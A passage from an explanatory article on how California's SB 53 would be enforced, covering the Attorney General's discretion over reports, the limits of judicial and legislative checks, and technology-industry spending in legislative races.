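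Most of the lawyers and agents who would handle a report are career employees, who keep their jobs whoever wins an election. They can recommend an investigation, record their reasons and object if a superior drops a case because of a donor. But the Attorney General makes the final decision, and they can't sue without his approval.

Judges offer good protection against a suit that an Attorney General brings for publicity, because the state still has to prove its claims. They offer much less protection when the Attorney General does nothing, because SB 53 doesn't require the office to investigate or sue.

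The Legislature can hold hearings, ask how many reports the office has reviewed and change its budget. But legislators face some of the same pressures as Bonta. Technology interests supplied at least 20% of the money given to outside groups in this year's legislative races, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at UC Riverside, told Jefferson Public Radio that money would be a big factor in new legislators' votes but not the only one, because "One billionaire isn't the same as 100,000 votes." Voters can counter the influence of money only if they know what their representatives have done.
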